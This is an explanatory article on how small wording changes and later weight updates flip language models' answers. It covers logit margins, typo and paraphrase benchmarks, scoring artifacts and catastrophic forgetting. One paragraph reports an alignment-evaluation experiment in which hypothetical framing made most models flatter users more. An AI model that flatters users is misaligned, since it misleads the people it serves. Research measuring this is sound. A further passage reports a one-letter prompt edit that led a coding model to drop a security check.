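# Sensitivity of language models to small input changes, and the stability of what they have learned

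## How a prompt becomes an answer, and what a small change can move

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt, the text a user gives it. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) list wording, the template around a question and even minor spelling errors among the changes that can alter an answer while the prompt's meaning stays the same. Further training can also make answers unstable. Developers keep training a model after they first build it, to add facts, skills or corrections, and the model can then start to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, even when the wording hasn't changed.

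A wording change is a small edit to a prompt (a synonym, a typo, a different format, a new order) that should not change the task or the correct answer. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model computes. An update is any later change to those weights or to the model's trainable memory. A flip is a case that the model answers correctly on the original prompt but wrongly after a wording change or an update. Both kinds of flip happen at the same point in the model, just before it picks a word, as following one question through the model shows.

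### One question, from text to token

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the prompt "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" to explain how such a model answers questions. The model's training text contained many lists of questions with their answers, so a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" after this prompt. If "Charles" is added to the prompt and the model runs again, "Darwin" becomes a likely next word.

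The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. Formatting can already matter at this stage, because a capital letter may turn a word into a different token.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in some small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from other positions in the text into the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already there. A token position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. According to the same textbook's chapter *Transformers*, the hidden state represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones.

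Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so in the example only the final colon can draw on the whole question. The model uses the colon's hidden state to predict the next token. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales this vector to a standard size. The output matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each token's output vector with the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products (plus, in some models, a fixed offset) to get that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token. Other methods draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can vary even when nothing has changed. Flips are therefore easiest to study under greedy decoding.

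### The margin

The logit margin is the logit of the correct next token minus the highest logit among the other tokens. If the correct token, "Charles", scores 7 and the best other token scores 5, the margin is 2. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the margin on the original prompt as a decision reserve, but caution that it does not independently measure the model's competence. Softmax preserves the margin as a difference in log-probabilities, because it divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when comparing two tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering model behaviour, derives this.

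Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters the output matrix, $u_y$ for the output vector of the correct token, $u_c$ for that of a rival, and $b_y$, $b_c$ for their offsets. The margin over that rival is $m_c = (u_y - u_c)\cdot h + (b_y - b_c)$. If the hidden state moves by $\Delta h$ and the output matrix stays fixed, subtracting the old margin from the new one leaves

$$\Delta m_c = (u_y - u_c)\cdot \Delta h.$$

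The margin changes by the dot product of the shift and the difference between the two output vectors. Wu (2026) proves in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* that this is exact for large shifts as well as small ones.

In an invented two-dimensional example, "Charles" has the output vector (2, 1) and its rival "Alfred" has (1, 2) (Alfred Russel Wallace is a plausible wrong answer). With a hidden state of (3, 1), "Charles" scores 7 and "Alfred" scores 5. Subtracting the output vector for "Alfred" from the one for "Charles" gives (1, −1).

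Moving the hidden state by (4, 4), a shift of length 5.7, raises both logits by 12, to 19 and 17, so the margin is still 2. Moving it by (−1.1, 1.1), a shift of length 1.6, changes the logits to 5.9 and 6.1. "Alfred" now has the higher logit, although this shift is less than a third as long as the first. Dividing the margin by the length of the difference vector gives the length of the shortest shift in any direction that produces a tie, here 2/1.41, or about 1.4.

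A real vocabulary has many rival tokens, and a shift that doesn't let one of them win may let another. Suppose a third token, "The", has the output vector (0, 4). It starts in third place with a score of 4, but after the shift by (4, 4) it scores 20 and beats "Charles" at 19. Its boundary was already the nearer one before the shift, at a distance of 0.8. Wu points out that the rival with the closest boundary need not have the second-highest logit, and that one has to search the whole vocabulary again for the winner after a shift. Llama 3.1, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

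The identity applies to the hidden state after the last normalisation. In the design used in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), that normalisation sits just before the output matrix. It divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of dimensions. For (3, 1), this gives a margin over "Alfred" of 0.89. Adding the harmless (4, 4) before the normalisation reduces the margin to 0.33, because the longer vector is scaled down more, including the part that favours "Charles". The answer stays the same, but a much smaller push would now change it. When a shift occurs earlier in the network, the layers in between can also amplify, turn or cancel it. Hu and colleagues estimated the margin change linearly from the hidden state halfway up one model, and the estimate predicted failures less well than the original margin alone.

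### Displacement and drift

A hidden state depends on the prompt and on the weights, so there are two ways to move it. Displacement is the change that a wording change causes while the weights stay fixed. Drift is the change that an update causes while the prompt stays fixed. With $h(x, W)$ for the hidden state of prompt $x$ under weights $W$, a reworded prompt $x'$ and updated weights $W'$,

$$\text{displacement} = h(x', W) - h(x, W), \qquad \text{drift} = h(x, W') - h(x, W).$$

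Either one can take the place of $\Delta h$ in the margin identity. Because the output matrix acts only on the hidden state, a shift of a given size along the difference vector reduces the margin by the same amount whether it came from a synonym or a month of further training.

A displacement from rewording and a drift from updated weights can therefore add up. With only "Charles" and "Alfred" as candidates again, and a margin of 2, a displacement of (−0.6, 0.6) reduces the margin by 1.2 and a drift of (−0.5, 0.5) reduces it by 1.0. Either one alone leaves the answer right, but together they bring the margin to −0.2 and make it wrong. In an actual model, the combined change may not equal the sum of the two, since the updated weights may respond to the rewording differently from the old ones. The difference is the interaction term.

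Displacement is the easier of the two to observe. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) presents factual questions for which a paraphrase turned a right answer wrong. It applies the output matrix to the hidden state at every layer to compare the model's preference for the right and wrong tokens. The preference shifted in the late layers. The paper treats this only as diagnostic evidence, which seems right because the intermediate hidden states were never trained to go through the output matrix, so the readings are rough.

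Wu splits the drift in any one layer's output into two parts. One comes from the layer's new weights acting on the old inputs, and the other comes from the changed inputs that earlier layers now supply. A layer can therefore produce different output even if its own weights haven't changed. If the output matrix is frozen, for example, the logits can change only through the hidden state.

### Kinds of update

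Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, using the same procedure as its original training. The procedure compares the predicted next token with the real one and adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common alternative that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it, so an input $x$ produces $xW + xAB$ instead of $xW$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product $AB$ has the same shape as $W$, so developers can add it to $W$ permanently or take it out again.

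Knowledge editing tries to change individual facts while skipping most of the training. The well-known methods ROME and MEMIT treat part of the feed-forward network as a store that maps keys (input vectors) to values (output vectors), and solve for a weight change that makes a chosen key return a new value. AlphaEdit, a later method, also requires that the change not affect the values returned for the keys of knowledge worth preserving. Wu objects that this protects old knowledge only while its keys stay the same, and continued training changes them.

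When developers update a model on one task after another with LoRA, they can keep training one shared adapter, or train a new one for each task and merge it into the weights before the next. The total drift on an old question is the sum of the drifts from each round, which may reinforce or cancel one another. Wu ran seven tasks in a row under both schemes, and under a third that writes only to a separate memory table, and used the margin identity to connect this drift with forgetting.

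All three of Wu's schemes leave the output matrix unchanged, as the identity requires, but other updates may change it. Many models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output vectors, so training one trains the other. When the output vectors change, the change in the margin includes an extra term equal to the change in $u_y - u_c$ multiplied by the new hidden state, plus any change in the offsets. That term can be large. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) froze different groups of parameters in turn and found forgetting concentrated in the output vectors of tokens that the new training text rarely contains. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups that trained stably. The identity is therefore always exact for wording changes, which leave the weights alone, but it is exact for updates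 only when the output matrix stays fixed.

Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a neural network trains on new data. Research on it dates back to work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and it has since been found in image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models. It happens because old and new knowledge share weights, so an adjustment that raises the score of a new answer also changes the hidden states of unrelated questions. Retention, by contrast, is how well a model can still use earlier knowledge after later updates. A model stops giving an old answer once drift has reduced that answer's margin to zero, but the fact may still be stored inside the model.

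### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree partly about how much prompt sensitivity there is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the reported sensitivity to scoring rules that reject a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way. When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation shrank substantially.

Researchers who accept that the sensitivity is real disagree about what in the hidden state produces a flip. Liu and Chu emphasise the size of the change, arguing that models push prompts with the same meaning apart and that the large gap makes it hard to guarantee similar outputs. Hu and colleagues emphasise its direction, since two rewrites can both move the hidden state a long way while only one changes the answer. The worked example above favours direction at the output matrix, where the identity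 is exact, but it doesn't show how often real rewrites move the hidden state in a direction that changes the answer. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that a large change can also have little effect one step later, since the logits of improbable tokens can move a long way and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

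Researchers disagree about whether updating a model erases old facts or only hides them. Palit and colleagues trained a model on new facts alone. Its recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although those facts never reappeared in training, so they must have survived the collapse. The same experiments also showed a slower loss that did not reverse, which is some evidence that updates also erase facts.

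Sensitivity to small input changes and instability in what a model has learned may make each other worse. If an update leaves old answers with smaller margins over the alternatives, a rewording that used to be harmless should start to change some of them. Some evidence points the other way. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites a comparison of open models in which fine-tuning was associated with lower prompt sensitivity, but warns that such a comparison does not show how fine-tuning changed any one model. Showing that requires measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning.

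## How much answers change when only the wording changes

Early studies of prompt sensitivity, from 2022 to 2024, used models that developers have since replaced. In 2022 Yao Lu and colleagues studied prompts that contain a few worked examples before the real question, and found that the order of the examples can change a model's score. According to the review in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), the order often mattered more than the number of examples. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting choices that carry no meaning. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Changing the numbers usually changes the correct answer, so GSM-Symbolic tests whether a model can solve the same kind of problem again, not whether it gives the same answer when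 a question is reworded.

### Noise between identical runs

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites experiments in which identical requests produced different outputs, both under greedy decoding and on hosted services that should have been deterministic. An experiment that runs an original prompt once and a reworded one once therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from this run-to-run variation. Suppose that 4% of a model's correct answers turn wrong on a second run of the same prompts. If 5% turn wrong after a synonym replaces a word, the synonym probably accounts for only about one of those five percentage points.

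*DecoyCount* (2026), a visual counting benchmark, estimates how large a difference between two runs must be to exceed chance. It ran each model three times in every condition and found a standard deviation σ of 0.70 percentage points between identical runs. The difference between two runs includes the error of both, so its standard deviation is √2σ. If only chance is involved, the difference stays within 1.96 × √2σ, about 1.9 points, 95% of the time, and *DecoyCount* treats any smaller gap as no difference. GPT-6 Astra had the least noise and Kimi K3 the most.

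That threshold applies to overall scores. Individual answers can change in both directions and leave the score unchanged, so a study of flipped answers also has to count flips between repeated runs.

### Typos

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one word in ten in the prompts of four benchmarks. In some prompts they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains"), and in others they swapped two adjacent letters ("meltde"). For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave every word intact. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and GSM8K. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions per benchmark, with three random seeds and greedy decoding.

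The fillers made almost no difference, but the damaged letters lowered scores considerably. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. Damaging three words in ten lowered the average over all models and benchmarks from 74% to below 40%. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key typos and to 85.8% with swapped letters, although this test used only 100 questions per benchmark.

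Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage from typos to tokenization. A misspelled word usually splits into several rare tokens, and the model's attention shifts towards them. Among 4,160 cases that a model had answered correctly on the clean prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in this splitting nearly doubled the odds that the answer became wrong. A control that held prompt length equal gave weaker support. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 66.2% with harmless padding, but 68.2% with swapped letters, which split words just as much as the neighbouring-key typos. The kind of fragment seems to matter, since misreadings typical of text-scanning software split words even more yet barely changed scores, perhaps because such fragments appear often in training data.

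The effect of a typo also depends on where it falls. The same team took maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part. Scores fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant part, a drop that chance could explain.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared typos with other wording changes on models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They added stray characters around the prompt, inserted extra context or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. The table below gives the loss from the worst variant in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

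| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, but paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to free rewording, or that a language model's paraphrase makes the question easier by standardising its language. Each figure is the worst result in a group, so it overstates the typical loss, and noise lowers the worst result further. In 63% of cases, a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models.

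*Brittlebench* also separates hard questions from questions whose result depends on the wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the wording. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much results on the same question vary with wording. Two models can have the same ordinary score of 50% but differ in these terms. If one model always gets the same half of the questions right, whatever the wording, its second term is zero. If the other gets each question right in half of its wordings, its first term is zero.

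Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second term's share of the total, and find that it can reach about half for a given model. This share can mislead when a model is very accurate. A model that got every question right in 99 wordings out of 100 would have a brittleness of 100%, although it almost never failed. Because they ran each prompt once, the second term also includes run-to-run noise, so they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

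### Code and open-ended answers

Generated code is a good place to look for the effect of a tiny edit, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B) in five programming languages. Their benchmark has two tests per task, one for whether the code works and one for whether it avoids a particular security weakness. To check for noise, they first generated three programs from each unedited prompt, and the outcome varied in only 2 of 324 cases. They then tried 18 edits on every token of each prompt, changing one letter, changing three letters or substituting a similar token.

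In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder. Its original program checked that every file stayed inside the folder. After the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the task description, the new program left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the machine. Edits did more harm than good overall, but some helped. In another task, changes to the words "user ID" led Qwen3-Coder to add a security check it had left out before.

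The results show that a one-letter change can decide whether code is safe, but not that such changes often do. The researchers count a weakness as affected when at least 10 edits changed the result. A prompt of 100 to 146 tokens receives roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edits, so the threshold is about half a percent of them. When they raised it to 50 edits, fewer weaknesses showed a change in security alone. At most positions only a few of the 18 edits had any effect, so the exact edit usually mattered more than its position. The results were similar with random sampling, where they drew ten programs per prompt and used a significance test to separate the effect of an edit from chance.

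Xie and colleagues looked at open-ended requests, such as creative writing and programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each, Qwen-Plus answered all 132,000 versions, and Grok-4-fast scored every answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score across their eleven versions had a smaller spread. The fitted line is

$$\text{average score} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

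and the spread accounts for 70% of the variance in the average ($R^2 = 0.70$).

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If all eleven versions score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 35 instead, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Scores are also capped at 100, which leaves little room for spread among very good answers. With one answer per version, the spread also includes noise from the model and from the judge.

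Stable, high-scoring instructions tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues built a tool that adds such terms and directions to a request, for example by turning "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards. In programming tasks, the tool reduced the variation in scores by 40.7%, while the average score held steady or rose. Vague requests leave a model several reasonable ways to respond, so vague wording probably causes some of the variation.

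Wording may also affect alignment evaluations, which test behavior such as whether a model lies under pressure or flatters its user. These tests often use a fixed set of prompts, so a worrying result may depend on how someone happened to phrase them. One small experiment in 2026 took seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery, reworded them in 26 ways and gave them to 14 models, with 20 runs of each original prompt and four of each variant. The results were noisy and mostly inconsistent across models and tests. In the flattery test, however, almost every model's behavior changed more after rewording than between identical runs. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased flattery, especially in weaker models. Seven prompts are too few to show how common such effects are, and a hypothetical question is arguably a different question.

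### What the scoring adds

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. It bases this on twelve templates that GPT-4o wrote, which differ in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

The older scoring method for multiple-choice questions, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that a model gives to each answer option. It doesn't use the text the model would write. One template asks for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The natural next token there is "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may reveal little about the model's choice. Rules that match written answers to a reference are also sensitive to wording. The word-overlap score used for questions about stories gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

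On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 cannot spread that far. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

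Two further results in *Flaw or Artifact?* suggest that the judge's scores were not stable merely because it was lenient and overlooked real differences. On a set of maths problems, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's. Three people also marked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Better models don't explain the improvement either, since using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B, an older model.

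The argument is strong for templates, and the small losses from paraphrasing in *Brittlebench* are consistent with it. It is weaker for typos, which damage the question itself. It doesn't apply to the security results, because Sternfeld and colleagues ran the generated code. It applies more to Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K results, because they extract the final number from a prescribed format. If a damaged prompt makes a model abandon that format, the scorer can mark a correct answer wrong.

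### Rewrites that change the task

Some rewordings slightly change the question, so a model that follows them should give a different answer. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes and asked for the 20 that most likely differ between two kinds of tissue. In the main ranking task, each model gave the same list in all ten runs of the same prompt. With a second wording, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same list again, while GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes and Gemini 3 kept only 3.

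Repeated runs didn't vary, so the difference isn't noise, but the prompts can explain it. In one prompt, the instruction is to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence. In the other, it is to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges that this may change the task. A careful analyst would also produce two different lists, so Gemini's change might be the better response. Claude's consistency doesn't prove its answers were good, since in a related ranking task every run returned 20 gene names that weren't in the table.

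The maths results with typos have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 GSM8K cases that the four open models had answered correctly before the researchers swapped characters. The answer became wrong in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a number and in 33% of the others. Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, which changes the problem, so the official answer no longer applies. Counting these cases as wording changes inflates the measured sensitivity on GSM8K, though 33% is still a substantial flip rate for models of this size.

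Xie and colleagues also include rewrites that deliberately add ambiguity, with words such as "roughly", and others that bury the instruction in unrelated background. Both may change what counts as a good answer. In *Brittlebench*, a language model judge and, for the riskiest edits, three human annotators checked samples of the rewrites, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed for the answer. The drop in scores it found after adding typos is therefore the best evidence here that a harmless edit can lower a strong model's score.

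### Stable averages, unstable answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* shows that average accuracy barely depends on the template, but individual answers are less stable. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time. This share was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The other 27% of questions had at least one right and one wrong answer. Twelve templates give each question many chances to get a different verdict, so a single change of template would flip far fewer than 27% of answers.

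The two findings are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, measured both. They changed logical terms in reasoning problems, for example "left of" to "right of", and kept only edits that left a solver's final answer unchanged. These edits go further than wording changes because the reasoning has to change. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B was 81.2% on the original problems and 82.1% after either one or two edits. But its verdict changed, in one direction or the other, on 16% of the problems with one edit and 27% of those with two. Many of the tests are small, and judging from the percentages, the 27% figure seems to rest on only 26 problems. Still, a stable average is of little use to someone who asks one question and gets one answer.

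### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Stronger models usually lose less to typos. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 8.0 and 9.3 points to neighbouring-key typos, while the four small open models lost 11.2 to 14.6. With swapped letters, the two GPT models lost 6.0 and 5.0 points and the small models lost 12.9 to 17.2. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points and that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 13. The trend isn't reliable elsewhere. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 lost more on average than Qwen 3 32B and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and in the coding experiments gpt-oss 120B tended to be more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B.

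Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 handled misspellings worse when they set its reasoning effort to high, although longer reasoning might be expected to help by giving a model time to notice a misspelling and recover. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean prompts and after neighbouring-key typos.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off: clean | Reasoning off: typos | Reasoning on: clean | Reasoning on: typos |
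|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 89% | 70% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 91% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Over the 400 questions, typos reduced the number of correct answers by a net 37 with reasoning off and 59 with it on. Swapped letters reduced it by 20 and 35. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, which is plausible but untested. The sample is also small, and the 5.5-point gap between the two typo losses could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 3.6 points if the four scores behind it are treated as independent samples. On PIQA the pattern was reversed, with larger losses when reasoning was off.

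Thatikonda and colleagues found that more computation can make small models' verdicts more stable. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with inference-time scaling, which uses more computation on each answer, typically by generating several solutions and selecting among them. After one edit to the FOLIO problems, Gemma 3 1B changed 41% of its verdicts with ordinary reasoning and 3% with scaling. A model can also change few verdicts because it is consistently wrong, but scaling also raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on a set of ordering puzzles from 84% to 93%. Scaling made Qwen3-4B less stable on the same puzzles, where the share of verdicts it changed after two edits rose from 3% to 10%.

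These results are compatible because they concern different edits and different ways of using computation. Generating several solutions helps when their errors are independent, but when the prompt contains a typo, every solution starts from the same damaged text. Correcting the text first didn't work reliably either. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B correct the typos before answering, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Reasoning can still be worth the extra computation on damaged prompts. On GSM8K problems with swapped letters, GPT-4o scored 40% when it answered directly and 70% when it reasoned step by step, although reasoning widened the gap between its scores on clean and damaged problems from 2 points to 20.

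These typo experiments cover models only up to GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The low noise of GPT-6 Astra in *DecoyCount* makes it easier to measure small effects of wording on that model, but is little evidence of how large those effects are. For example, Gemini 3 gave identical results on repeated runs of Riasat's ranking task, but revising the instruction still replaced 17 of the 20 genes on its list.

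## The view that reworded prompts grow further apart inside the model

One explanation of prompt sensitivity is that language models move prompts with the same meaning further apart as they process them. On this account, the hidden states of two wordings start close together but end up so far apart that the model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer. Image classifiers, by contrast, tend to bring pictures of the same class together from layer to layer, which helps them give those pictures the same label. Liu and Chu make the most detailed case for this explanation, using a mathematical bound and measurements on eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters.

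For comparison, they trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on small pictures in ten classes. The average distance between pictures of the same class fell through the first three of the network's four stages, then rose in the fourth. Across the three points in training they compared, tighter groups in the third stage went with better classification.

### A bound on the change in score

Liu and Chu treat everything above a chosen layer as a function. It takes the hidden state $h$ at that layer and returns $\log p(y \mid h)$, the log-probability of a next token $y$, which is usually the correct answer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings and $\Delta h$ the displacement between them. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function near $h_0$ with a straight line:

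$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot \Delta h.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

$$|g \cdot \Delta h| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the answer must have nearly the same log-probability under both wordings, but a large value allows the log-probabilities to differ.

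Liu and Chu measured the two lengths on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, put into twelve templates, and on 500 open-ended instructions. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the length of the displacement rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shortened with depth, but not enough to offset this, so the bound rose too. The bound trended upward in all eleven models.

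They then compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure that gives, for each question, the share of template pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A model that answers correctly under 6 of 12 templates scores 0.55, because 36 of the 66 pairs have one right and one wrong answer. Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher score. But each family has only two or three models, which differ in size and accuracy as well as in the bound.

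In most cases typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. This fits the larger losses from typos in *Brittlebench*.

Finally, Liu and Chu tested whether the displacement causes the difference in output. They ran the model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from the other wording, and let the remaining layers run. This sets the displacement at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about two. The difference shrank in every model, and it shrank more when the state was replaced at a deeper layer.

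### What a rising bound shows

The bound limits how much a score can change but does not measure the actual change. In the two-dimensional example with "Charles" and "Alfred", "Charles" starts with a probability of 0.88 and the gradient has a length of 0.17. The harmless shift by (4, 4) has a bound of 0.95, although it does not change the log-probability. The shift by (−1.1, 1.1), which flips the answer, has a bound of only 0.26.

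That second shift lowers the log-probability by 0.67, which is more than its bound allows. The bound is certain to hold only for the linear estimate, and the true function is curved. The estimate is reliable when the displacement is small. Liu and Chu justify using it by saying that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but their main finding is that such prompts end up far apart. They acknowledge that the linear estimate may introduce errors. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues on a larger model, the linear estimate ranked a failing case above a safe one 68% of the time, compared with 87% for the original margin alone.

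The rise from layer to layer is also weaker evidence than it looks. For a given pair of prompts, the change in the final log-probability is the same whichever layer the expansion starts from, so if the bound keeps rising, it is getting looser. Geometrically, the displacement and the gradient are getting closer to perpendicular, and a growing part of the displacement has no effect on the answer's score. Some of the early rise may also come from measuring the displacement at the last position, because attention needs several layers to bring the differences in wording there.

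As a check, Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with a random digit as the token $y$ instead of one of the answer options. The bound was higher for digits than for options, even though the actual difference in log-probability was much lower.

The overwriting test is better evidence, because removing the displacement did remove much of the difference. However, the test replaces the whole vector, including its direction, so it can't show that the displacement's length is what matters. Overwriting has a stronger effect at deeper layers, but this doesn't show that the displacement becomes more harmful there. After the last layer, the overwritten state alone determines the next token, so overwriting there would remove the entire difference by design. Any difference that remains after overwriting at an earlier layer must come from other positions in the prompt, which later layers can still read.

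### Longer vectors and different endings

Hidden states get longer with depth, which makes distances between them larger even if the angles stay the same. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), their length grows by a factor of 4.3 across the layers analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth from the way layers add their outputs. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has an expected squared length of $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. A later layer then needs a longer output to have the same influence, which speeds up the growth.

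Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 10 degrees are 1.7 apart. If both become 4.4 times as long and the angle stays the same, the distance grows to 7.7. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances in ResNet, but they used raw distances in the language models. The contrast between a classifier that moves its inputs closer together and a language model that moves them further apart therefore rests on two different measures.

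This problem affects the bound less. If the vectors at some layer become twice as long and the next layer scales them back, the displacement doubles and the gradient halves, so their product is unchanged. Liu and Chu found a pattern of this kind in some layers of Pythia and GPT-2, where the displacement suddenly fell and the gradient jumped at the same point.

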